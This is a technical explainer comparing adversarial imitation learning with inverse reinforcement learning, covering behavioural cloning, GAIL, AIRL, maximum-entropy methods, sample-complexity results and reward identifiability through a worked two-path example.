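# Adversarial imitation learning and explicit reward recovery: how they differ and why the boundary is disputed

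## What does each family set out to learn?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from demonstrations, which record the states an expert passed through and the actions the expert took there. It is useful for tasks such as driving or walking, which people can do more easily than they can specify. Two families of imitation learning methods share much of their mathematics but differ in what they produce. Adversarial imitation learning produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Explicit reward recovery, which most of the literature calls inverse reinforcement learning, produces a reward, a function that scores states, or states and actions. A policy is quicker to use because it is already trained, but it can stop working when the environment changes, whereas an engineer can use a reward to train a new policy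 for the changed environment.

### States, rewards and policies

Researchers in both families model the task as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the angles of a robot's joints and the position of a cup, and the agent takes an action. The environment's dynamics give the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The reward assigns a number to each state or state-action pair, and a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. Later rewards usually count for less, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards over a whole run. Reinforcement learning is the search, mostly by trial and error, for a policy with a high expected return.

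In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person specifies the reward. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is often easier than writing the policy, since the person states the goal and leaves the steps to the algorithm. It can still be hard, because even fitting a peg into a hole from camera images takes a non-trivial reward, and tasks that involve people take far more complex ones. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from demonstrations.

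Using that evidence requires a model of how experts act on rewards. If experts were assumed to take a best action every time, a single mistake in the recordings would rule out almost any interesting reward. In the most popular model, as Gleave and Toyer describe it, the expert maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The resulting soft-optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). Here Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s plus the rewards and entropy bonuses expected afterwards, and α, the temperature, sets the weight of the bonus. Better actions are more likely but not certain, so a mistake in the data is improbable rather than impossible.

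### The two-path example

A toy problem with one real decision shows most of the difference between the two families. From a start state S, the agent goes left to L or right to R. In the training environment, L leads to a goal G, and R leads to a dead end D, where the run stops. The true reward is 2 in G and 0 everywhere else. There is no discounting (γ = 1), and the temperature is 1.

Going left is then worth 2 and going right is worth 0, so the soft-optimal expert goes left with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 7.39/8.39 = 0.881. Its expected return is 2 × 0.881 = 1.76, and its entropy bonus of 0.37 brings the total to 2.13, the highest total any policy can achieve. An agent that always went left would get a return of 2 but no entropy bonus.

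The field also relies heavily on the occupancy measure, which counts how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted: ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s). For the expert, it is 0.881 for going left at S and 0.119 for going right, then 0.881 for L and for G, and 0.119 for R and for D. Multiplying these values by the reward and adding them up again gives the expected return of 1.76. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses a result from earlier work that, as long as the dynamics stay fixed, each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. A learner that reproduces the expert's occupancy measure therefore reproduces the expert's policy, without anyone having to specify what the expert was trying to achieve.

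### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from demonstrations, uses neither a reward nor a discriminator. It treats the recordings as labelled examples, with the state as input and the expert's action as the correct answer, and fits the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. About 881 of a thousand two-path demonstrations would go left, so the cloned policy would go left with probability close to 0.881. The method requires no access to the environment during training, and roboticists use it widely.

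Errors can compound over long tasks. Training covers only the states that the expert visited, so one small error can carry the clone into a state that no demonstration contains, where another error is more likely. A physical robot may be unable to recover. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that a failed attempt may leave the machine in a state from which the original plan cannot continue. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound. If the clone errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then over T steps the clone's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, and in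 some problems it grows that fast. This is because the clone has a chance ε of leaving the expert's path at each of T steps, and leaving it can spoil all the steps that remain. With 100 steps and one error in a thousand, isolated mistakes would add 0.1 to the total cost, while the bound allows 10. DAgger, the remedy that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell propose, runs the learner's own policy, asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches, and retrains on the enlarged dataset.

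How much errors compound in practice is less settled than the older papers suggest. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss can avoid quadratic growth. If the expert is deterministic and the learner uses one policy at every step, the reward lost relative to the expert grows only linearly with the length of the task, and does not grow at all if the total reward stays within a fixed range. The proof assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy, and the result may depend heavily on that assumption. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports a strong dependence on task length in its cloning experiments and suggests that a mismatch between the expert and the learner's policy class explains this more than a shortage of data does.

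Errors compound worse when actions are continuous, as motor commands are. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed tasks in which the error of any smooth, deterministic learned policy grows exponentially with task length, even though disturbances in the underlying system die out by themselves. Robot builders partly avoid this problem through action chunking, which means training the policy to predict several consecutive actions at once. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) report that chunking raised the success rate on 90 simulated manipulation tasks from 68.9 to 89.2 percent. They attribute part of such gains to reduced compounding.

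Compounding error is a reason to prefer either family to cloning, but hardly a reason to prefer one family to the other. Ho and Ermon write that it is not an issue for inverse reinforcement learning, because a learned cost ranks whole trajectories instead of single decisions. But the negative result of Simchowitz and colleagues also covers inverse reinforcement learning if the learner gets nothing beyond the demonstrations. It helps to let the policy act in the environment, or in a model of it, so that training can correct it in the states it actually reaches. Methods in both families normally do this.

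### A generator against a discriminator

The adversarial family took its central idea from image generation. A generative adversarial network consists of two models trained together. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator classifies samples as real or generated. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to the technique, compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. As the discriminator improves, it exposes new flaws for the generator to correct. Ideally, training ends when generated samples are indistinguishable from real ones.

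In adversarial imitation, the policy takes the generator's place, and the samples are the states and actions it produces. The discriminator outputs D, its estimate of the probability that a sample came from the expert. A two-path learner that began by choosing at random would go right far more often than the expert. The discriminator would learn to give right turns a low D, and training the policy to get a higher D would shift it towards the left. GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced and which is still the standard reference for the family, works this way.

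Common methods of explicit reward recovery, like those of adversarial imitation, alternate between a scoring function and a policy. They start with a candidate reward, find the policy that is soft-optimal for it, compare the result with the demonstrations and revise the reward. Adversarial imitation uses the scoring function to learn a policy, whereas reward recovery aims to learn the reward itself and may use the policy only to test it.

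### When the exits change places

If we swap the exits of the two-path example, so that L leads to the dead end D and R leads to the goal G, only the dynamics change. The reward is still 2 in G and 0 elsewhere.

A policy copied in the training environment still goes left with probability 0.881, which now leads to D. It reaches G in only 11.9 percent of runs, so its expected true return is 2 × 0.119 = 0.24. A policy trained afresh on the true reward in the new environment goes right with probability 0.881 and has an expected return of 1.76, the same as the expert's before the swap. The copied policy fails because it reproduces the expert's behavior perfectly, and that behavior suited the old exits. The example involves no compounding error or shortage of demonstrations.

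If adversarial imitation succeeds completely, it produces that copy, so its result is also 0.24. Running the method again in the new environment with the old recordings may not help, because no policy there can match them. Any policy that passes through L in 88 percent of runs also ends in D in 88 percent of runs, whereas the expert's recordings pair L with G. A compromise between the mismatches need not lead to the goal.

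Explicit reward recovery could reach 1.76, depending on which reward it finds. A reward of 2 for turning left at S, and 0 for everything else, would explain the demonstrations just as well as a reward of 2 for being in G, but a policy newly trained on it after the swap would go straight to the dead end. Gleave and Toyer call this lack of constraint a key challenge for the whole approach, since many rewards fit the same behaviour and some of them lead to different behaviour only in situations the expert never faced.

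### Two motives

Ho and Ermon observed that people who ran inverse reinforcement learning often had no use for the reward. Many such algorithms solved a complete reinforcement learning problem every time they adjusted the cost, which took an extremely large amount of computation. Researchers then judged the outcome by how well the resulting policy acted. If the aim is to act, Ho and Ermon asked, "why, then, must we learn a cost function"? Their experiments gave some support to skipping that step. On a simulated humanoid, cloning never got beyond 60 percent of the expert's performance, while GAIL equalled the expert with every amount of data they tried. On a simple reaching task, however, cloning needed fewer demonstrations. GAIL also took about as many steps in the environment as it had taken to train the experts from the true cost.

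Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead wanted a reward that could be optimised again in a new environment or used as evidence of what an agent intends. They describe the policy that GAIL produces as "a less portable representation for transfer". Their own method, AIRL, gives the discriminator a structure from which a reward can be read. One of their tests closely resembles the swapped exits. A point in a small maze must pass a wall on the left during training and on the right at test. The copied policy kept to the old route, which the wall now blocked, and so did policies trained on several of the learned rewards. Only one version of AIRL reached the goal consistently.

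Fu and colleagues also compared AIRL with GAIL on four standard control tasks in which the environment stayed the same. The two methods performed about equally well, which they take as evidence against the belief that recovering a reward is an inefficient way to imitate. For that comparison, though, they let the reward depend on actions as well as states, which is not the form they recommend for transfer.

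Researchers disagree about whether these are two separate families. Fu and colleagues write that GAIL is "not an IRL algorithm" that seeks to recover rewards, while the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it among the adversarial methods for inverse reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) treats all adversarial imitation as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, whereas *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) treats inverse reinforcement learning as a kind of adversarial imitation.

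## How do methods recover a reward explicitly?

Explicit reward recovery needs a rule for deciding whether a candidate reward explains the demonstrations. The first algorithms required the expert's policy to be optimal for the reward, but far too many rewards satisfy that condition. The most popular methods now search for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. This problem is better posed but takes much more computation to solve, and some later work has focused on reducing that computation.

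### Conditions for an optimal policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began by describing every reward for which a known policy is optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and label the actions so that the expert's choice is a₁ in every state. Let R be the list of rewards, one per state, P₁ the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, and Pₐ the matrix under some other action a. The expected return from each state under the expert's policy is then (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, which is shorthand for R + γP₁R + γ²P₁²R and so on. The policy is optimal exactly when

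(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state and for every alternative a. In words, the expert's action leads on average to next states worth at least as much as those any other action leads to. The derivation in Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes clear why the current state's own reward is missing from the comparison: the agent collects it whichever action it takes.

Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, satisfies the inequality. The left-hand side is then zero, because no action can be better than another if every state has the same reward. In the two-path example, the only choice is at S, so the condition for "always go left" reduces to r(L) + r(G) ≥ r(R) + r(D). The true reward satisfies this, since 2 ≥ 0. So does a reward of zero in all four states, and so does a penalty of 50 in D with zero elsewhere.

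The real two-path expert also goes right in 11.9 percent of runs. A strictly optimal agent would take both turns only if they were equally good, so assuming strict optimality would rule out the true reward.

Ng and Russell called the surplus of solutions degeneracy. As a heuristic, they proposed choosing the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. Because the conditions are linear in R, a standard linear programme can find this reward. If every reward in the two-path example had to lie between −1 and 1, the programme would put +1 on L and G and −1 on R and D. The expert's behaviour gives no reason to prefer that choice over the other solutions. Ng and Russell also gave a version for rewards built from a few known quantities, and one for the more realistic case where only recorded trajectories of the policy are available.

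### Matching the expert's features

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes reinforcement learning as founded on the idea that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", but its guarantee covers only the policy. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, w·φ(s). For a car, the features might record whether it has just hit something or is in the middle lane. A policy's expected return is then w·μ, where μ is the vector of its feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature. Two policies with the same μ earn the same expected return whatever the weights are. If their μ vectors are within ε of each other, their expected returns differ by at most ε, provided the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

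The algorithm keeps a growing collection of policies:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε. Otherwise, find the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

At the end, either a person picks an acceptable policy from the collection, or the learner draws one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities chosen so that the mixture's feature expectations are close to the expert's.

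Suppose the features in the two-path problem mark visits to L, R, G and D, and the starting policy always goes right. The widest margin comes from weights that favour L and G over R and D, and the optimal policy for those weights always goes left. The expert's feature expectations lie on the line between those of the two policies, so the algorithm stops. Randomly choosing "always left" in 88.1 percent of runs and "always right" in the rest reproduces the expert's visits exactly. But the weights don't explain the expert's behaviour, because an agent that optimised them would never go right. Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm need not recover the true reward.

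They also bounded the number of demonstrations needed. With k features, (2k/(ε(1 − γ))²) log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough to come within ε of the expert's return with probability at least 1 − δ, so halving ε quadruples the bound. One of their test problems had 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99. For that problem, the formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations for an error of at most a tenth of the largest possible return, with 95 percent confidence. This is a worst-case bound, so fewer may be enough in practice.

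### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that feature matching leaves open not only the reward but also the policy, since many mixtures of policies have the same feature expectations. They proposed to choose, from all the distributions over paths that match the expert's features, the one with the highest entropy, because any other would express a preference that the data do not support. When the dynamics are deterministic, that distribution has a simple form:

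P(path) = exp(θ·f) / Z

Here f is the vector of the path's feature totals, θ is the vector of reward weights, and Z is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all possible paths. Paths with equal returns are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its return.

Gleave and Toyer start from the problem of maximising entropy subject to matching features. The weights θ enter this derivation indirectly, as the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints. Gleave and Toyer call it "(somewhat) justified" to interpret these multipliers as a reward, because the resulting policy solves equations very similar to those of ordinary planning.

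The learner fits θ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. The log-probability of one path is θ·f − log Z. Its first term changes with θ at the rate f, and log Z changes at the rate of the average f under the model, so over all the demonstrations the gradient is

(the expert's average features) − (the model's expected features).

Fitting raises a state's weight when the expert visits that state more often than the model predicts, and lowers it when the expert visits less often. Fitting stops when the expert's average visit counts match the model's, so the fitted model also satisfies Abbeel and Ng's matching condition.

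### Fitting the two-path reward

L, R, G and D each have their own weight, and all four weights start at zero. Both paths then have a return of zero, so the model goes left half the time. The expert visits L and G with probability 0.881, so the gradient for each of their weights is 0.881 − 0.5 = +0.381. For R and D, the gradient is 0.119 − 0.5 = −0.381.

A step of size 1 moves the weights to +0.381 on L and G and −0.381 on R and D. The left path's return now exceeds the right path's by 4 × 0.381 = 1.52, so the model gives the left path a probability of 0.821. The gradient has shrunk to 0.060. After another step, the weights are at ±0.441 and the probability is 0.854.

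Gradient ascent ends with weights of +0.5 for L and G and −0.5 for R and D. The left path then has a return of 1 and the right path −1. The difference is 2, the same as under the true reward, so the model goes left with probability 0.881 and reproduces the expert exactly. But the true reward is 2 in G and 0 elsewhere. The demonstrations determine only the difference between the two returns, not how much of it comes from G. The algorithm divided the difference evenly because it started from zero and each step changed all four weights by the same amount, up for L and G and down for R and D. If it had started at the true reward, the gradient would have been zero and the weights would not have changed.

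### Taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They treated each of the road network's more than 300,000 segments as a state and used 22 features to describe a route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They assumed that drivers weigh these features the same way wherever they are going. This let the researchers learn a single set of weights from trips with different destinations.

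On 7,403 held-out trips, the most likely route under the model shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 percent for predicting the fastest route. The closest comparison model, which makes each turn more or less likely according to the cost of the best route after it, reached 77.3 percent, or 77.7 percent when the researchers used its learned costs to find the lowest-cost route. The gain over that model is small but statistically significant. Because the drivers' true reward was unknown, these results measure only how well the model predicts routes.

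### Random dynamics and causal entropy

The simple path formula works poorly when actions have uncertain outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues extended it to this case by multiplying exp(θ·f) by the probability of the transitions along the path, assuming that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show that this extension can make the modelled agent seek risk.

Suppose a safe road has a return of 1, while a shortcut has a return of 2 half the time and −100 otherwise. The extended formula gives the safe road a weight of e = 2.72 and the shortcut a weight of 0.5e² + 0.5e⁻¹⁰⁰ = 3.69, so the agent takes the shortcut in 58 percent of runs. The shortcut gets the larger weight because the formula treats its random outcome as something the agent can choose. Making the bad outcome worse hardly changes this, because its exponential is already close to zero.

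Maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart developed later, counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, each conditioned on what the agent knows at the time. The model then follows the soft-optimal policy used throughout the two-path example. At temperature 1 its values satisfy

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a), Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state, and the probability of an action is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The expectation now averages over outcomes before the exponential applies. The shortcut is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49, and the agent almost never takes it.

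The two methods coincide when the dynamics are deterministic. The gradient is still the expert's expected features minus the model's. When a neural network computes the reward, the derivatives of the reward replace the features. The feature-matching argument then no longer applies, although Gleave and Toyer report that the method still appears to work well in practice.

### The inner loop

The expert's half of the gradient is computed directly from the recordings. The model's half requires the heavy computation that Ho and Ermon objected to, because its expected features depend on the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, which changes at every update. For each update, the standard algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to compute the values V and Q, runs the resulting policy forwards to find how often it visits each state, and then changes the weights slightly.

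For two paths this takes one line of arithmetic. In general, one sweep of the backward computation takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a robot described by ten continuous quantities, each divided into ten levels, has ten billion states. Some very large problems have enough structure to remain manageable. The same survey describes a project that fitted a route-preference reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and reports a 16 to 24 percent improvement in global route quality. But a road map gives the dynamics in advance. For a robot arm pushing an unfamiliar object, the transition probabilities may be unknown, and the backward computation cannot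 be done without them.

### Guided cost learning

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) replaced the exact computation of Z, a sum over all possible trajectories, with an estimate based on samples from a policy trained alongside the reward. Importance sampling draws trajectories from this policy, q, and averages exp(return)/q(trajectory) over them. Dividing by q corrects for trajectories that the policy produces too often or too rarely. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) sets out the method and proves it equivalent to a particular form of adversarial training.

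With the fitted two-path reward, the accuracy of the estimate of Z depends heavily on the sampler. The left path has a return of 1 and the right path −1, so Z = e + 1/e = 3.09. If the sampler chooses each path half the time, left runs get a weight of 5.44 and right runs 0.74, which average to 3.09 over many runs. If it goes left only 1 percent of the time, the average is still correct in the long run, but about 60 percent of 50-run batches will contain no left runs and give an estimate of 0.37. If it goes left with probability 0.881, every run gets the same weight, 3.09, so a single run is enough to estimate Z.

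The ideal sampler is therefore the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, which the inner loop would have computed. Guided cost learning moves q towards this policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, maximising the learned reward plus entropy. It alternates these updates with updates to the reward, so it never has to fully solve the reinforcement learning problem for one reward before moving on to the next. The method also mixes the demonstrations into the samples to avoid missing good trajectories while the sampler is still poor. The transition probabilities cancel in the likelihood ratios, so the learner must run the policy in the environment but need not know the dynamics.

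This saving makes the gradient a noisy estimate, and its quality depends on a second learner that may lag behind. The method also uses the simple path formula, which is exact only for deterministic dynamics. Training produces both a cost function and a policy that acts on it.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

Until recently, theory gave little reason to think that reward recovery used demonstrations efficiently. In earlier analyses, the excess error fell as 1/√n with n demonstrations and grew with the square of the task's length. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proved a rate of 1/n for two quantities. The first is the squared error in the reward weights, with each direction weighted by how strongly it affects behaviour. The second is the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much further the learned distribution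 over whole trajectories is from the expert's than the distribution produced by the best available reward.

Reward recovery can be posed as a min-max problem, which chooses the reward that minimises the gap between the best achievable return plus entropy and the expert's recorded return. With unlimited data, this is equivalent to maximum likelihood. With finite data, the two are equivalent only if the dynamics are deterministic, because otherwise the recorded transitions include good or bad luck that has not averaged out. When the data are finite and the dynamics are random, the min-max problem is still convex, so every local optimum is a global one, but the likelihood problem is generally not convex.

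The proof makes several assumptions:

- The reward is a weighted sum of a finite number of known, bounded features.
- The model of behaviour includes an entropy bonus, with a fixed temperature above zero.
- Every change in the weights changes the soft-optimal behaviour, so the loss curves upwards in every direction.
- The learner has access to the decision process itself as well as the recordings, and there are enough recordings to pass a threshold that depends on the problem.

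The expert need not be soft-optimal for any reward in the class. If it isn't, the estimate approaches the reward that fits best. The recordings also need not cover every state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that, when the dynamics are deterministic and the class can represent the expert, no estimator can improve on the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors. The squared error in that case is of order αd/n, where d is the number of weights and α is the temperature.

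The two-path example fails the curvature assumption because its four weights affect behaviour only through one combination, r(L) + r(G) − r(R) − r(D). The analysis extends to such cases by ignoring the directions that don't affect behaviour, which leaves d = 1. With 1,000 demonstrations, the estimate of that combination would typically be off by about 0.1 from its true value of 2, and the learned policy's expected return would be off by about 0.02. The "fast" 1/n rate applies to the squares of these errors, so quadrupling the demonstrations would only halve the errors themselves.

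It also doesn't show that recovering a reward needs less data than cloning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that cloning achieves the same rate when a formula with d features can describe the expert's policy. Reward recovery has the advantage when the expert's reward is simple and its policy is complicated, and cloning has it when the reverse is true. Adversarial methods can reach a similar rate. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves an error of order 1/n in the number of demonstrations and 1/K in the number of practice episodes for an adversarial method that penalises both the reward and the policy. It measures error by a different, regularised criterion, so the two results can't be used to rank the families. The paper's comparison lists no practice episodes for the min-max method, but that method starts with access to the decision process,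 which the adversarial learner has to explore.

When the dynamics are random, it is still unknown whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute, even in small problems with finitely many states. The 2026 theorem also has no accompanying experiments, and it assumes linear rewards, which are far simpler than the neural networks that many applications use.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) extended the analysis to learners that can choose which environments the expert demonstrates in. Its algorithm first cycles through a set of environments with different dynamics, then requests demonstrations in whichever one is expected to add the most new information. The loss from using the learned reward anywhere in the set, counting the entropy bonus, falls roughly as 1/n, and the rate does not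 depend on the number of environments. The proof again assumes linear rewards, and a known temperature. In the paper's experiments, choosing environments this way produced an equally transferable reward with as few as one fifth of the demonstrations that the comparison methods needed.

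## How much of a reward can demonstrations reveal?

The two-path example showed that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that this often remains true even with unlimited data. The rewards that fit the data make up the feasible set, and an algorithm for explicit reward recovery returns one member of it.

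This ambiguity does not always matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that someone who wants an optimal policy needs only a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. If the expert is soft-optimal, every feasible reward meets that requirement in the training environment. A feasible reward may no longer meet it when the dynamics change, as they do when the exits swap.

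### Potential shaping

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to change a reward without changing the best policy. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and on every step from s to s′ add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Over a run, the additions are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …

Each positive term cancels with the next negative one, leaving only −Φ(s₀) (if the run ends, Φ counts as zero afterwards). The agent canninfluence its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. This holds for any dynamics, as long as the added term uses the state the agent actually reaches.

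In the two-path example, let Φ be 2 in G and 0 elsewhere. The agent gains 2 for moving from L to G and loses 2 when the run ends in G, so the reward arrives one step earlier. Written as a reward on states in the training environment, this is 2 in L and 0 everywhere else. After the exits change places, the shaping rule would reward the step from R to G, and a newly trained agent would still head for the goal. A learned table that lists 2 for L would still reward L, which now leads to the dead end. Shaping is harmless as a rule about transitions, but it can do a lot of harm once a learner stores its results as fixed numbers for states or actions.

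### Every reward that fits one expert

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the whole feasible set for a soft-optimal expert. At temperature 1, take the expert's policy π and any function v of the state. Then π is soft-optimal for the reward

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

The proof uses the equations for V and Q from maximum causal entropy. Suppose V = v. Adding γE[v(s′)] to the reward cancels the expectation and leaves Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s). Taking log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) then gives V(s) = v(s) + log Σₐ π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. So v solves the equations, and Cao and colleagues show that the equations have only one solution when γ is below 1. (The two-path example has no discounting, but its runs always end, which also makes the solution unique.) The soft-optimal policy is exp(Q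 − V), which equals π.

The formula also covers every reward for which π is soft-optimal. For any such reward, log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and rearranging this gives the formula with v = V.

Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. On a grid with 100 cells and four moves, a perfectly known policy would fix 300 of the reward's 400 numbers. Cao and colleagues trace the problem to Q, which adds the immediate reward to the value of what follows. Demonstrations reveal differences in Q, but not how much of it comes from the immediate reward and how much from later value.

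Any two rewards in this family differ by a shaping term computed with the training dynamics. The simplest member has v = 0, so the reward is log π(a|s). For the two-path expert, this is −0.13 for going left at S and −2.13 for going right. It's a valid answer to the recovery problem, but it only restates the policy as a reward.

All this depends on knowing the temperature. If the two-path expert's temperature were 0.5, going left in 88.1 percent of runs would imply a reward difference of 1 between the paths instead of 2.

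### Feasible rewards after the exits change places

Every reward in this table makes the left path worth 2 more than the right path in the training environment, but soft-optimal agents trained on different rewards after the swap can behave very differently.

| Reward | Runs that go right after the swap | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in G (the true reward) | 88.1% | 1.76 |
| 2 in L | 11.9% | 0.24 |
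| +0.5 in L and G, −0.5 in R and D | 50% | 1.00 |
| log π for each action at S | 11.9% | 0.24 |

The third reward is the one gradient ascent found when started from zero. After the swap, each path passes through one state worth +0.5 and one worth −0.5, so the agent is indifferent between them and reaches the goal half the time. It earns a higher return than the copied policy, but only because the initial weights happened to split the credit evenly.

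Demonstrations from the swapped environment settle the matter. An expert with the same true reward goes right there in 88.1 percent of runs, so the right path must be worth 2 more than the left. The two sets of recordings give

r(L) + r(G) − r(R) − r(D) = 2 (original exits)

r(R) + r(G) − r(L) − r(D) = 2 (swapped exits).

Adding the equations gives r(G) − r(D) = 2, and subtracting them gives r(L) = r(R). Every reward that satisfies both equations leads to the right behaviour in either environment.

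The common value of L and R could still be anything, because every run so far has passed through exactly one of them. Suppose that in a third environment, going right leads straight to G, while going left leads through L to D. A reward of 5 in L and R, 2 in G and 0 in D fits both experts, but an agent trained on it in this environment would go left in 95 percent of runs to collect the 5 in L, and would then end in D, the dead end.

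### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general theorem. If two experts share a reward but act under different dynamics or discount factors, the formula for the feasible set must give the same reward for both:

log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

The policies and dynamics are known, so these are nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, the values v₁ and v₂. They cannot rule out adding a constant to the reward, since that changes neither expert's behaviour. If they rule out every other change to the reward, the two experts' policies determine it up to that constant.

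Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an easy test for this. It is necessary and sufficient that the matrix of coefficients have rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. On a 100-cell grid, it was enough for the two environments to differ in how often a random step replaced the intended move, 40 percent of the time in one and 20 percent in the other. Two experts with different discount factors in the same environment also worked, because a more patient expert gives later rewards more weight relative to immediate ones.

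Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of experts is enough to reveal the full reward in environments with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, which changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. A farmer's decisions would never reveal a reward for sunny days, because nothing the farmer does makes the sun shine.

Getting such a reward wrong is also harmless, so Rolland and colleagues require only that an expert in a new environment would add no information about the reward beyond what the observed experts provide. Any reward that fits the observed experts then gives an optimal policy in the new environment. They tested this on a grid where wind with an exogenous direction pushes the agent around. The reward remained unidentifiable, but after four experts with different wind patterns, further experts added no information, and the recovered reward produced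 the optimal policy under a new wind pattern.

### Narrowing the class of rewards

When a second environment is unavailable, an alternative is to assume more about the reward. If it depends only on the state, an expert who chooses between two next states reveals the difference in value between them. Call two states linked if the expert can choose between them from some state, or if a chain of such choices connects them. Cao and colleagues proved that, with deterministic dynamics, one expert identifies a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. Fu and colleagues had relied on a similar condition for AIRL but had not stated the role of the actions precisely.

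The two-path example fails this condition. The choice at S links L with R, but no state offers a choice between G and D. This is why the ambiguity remained even among rewards that depended only on the state.

Demonstrations narrow down a reward more when it is built from a few known features. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a standard model of a firm deciding how much to invest, in which productivity changes independently of the firm's decisions. With an unrestricted reward and two experts, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed for identification. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the same two experts' demonstrations determined all three weights exactly, with no unknown constant. The result depends on having chosen the right features, which here came from the model.

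Economists have long made assumptions of this kind because they often want to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of Denmark's very high tax on new cars. The tax has changed so little that researchers can't measure the effect of a cut directly from past data. They instead estimated car owners' preferences and simulated their choices under lower rates. If two sets of preferences fit the past data equally well but imply different responses to a cut, the prediction depends on the assumptions used to choose between them.

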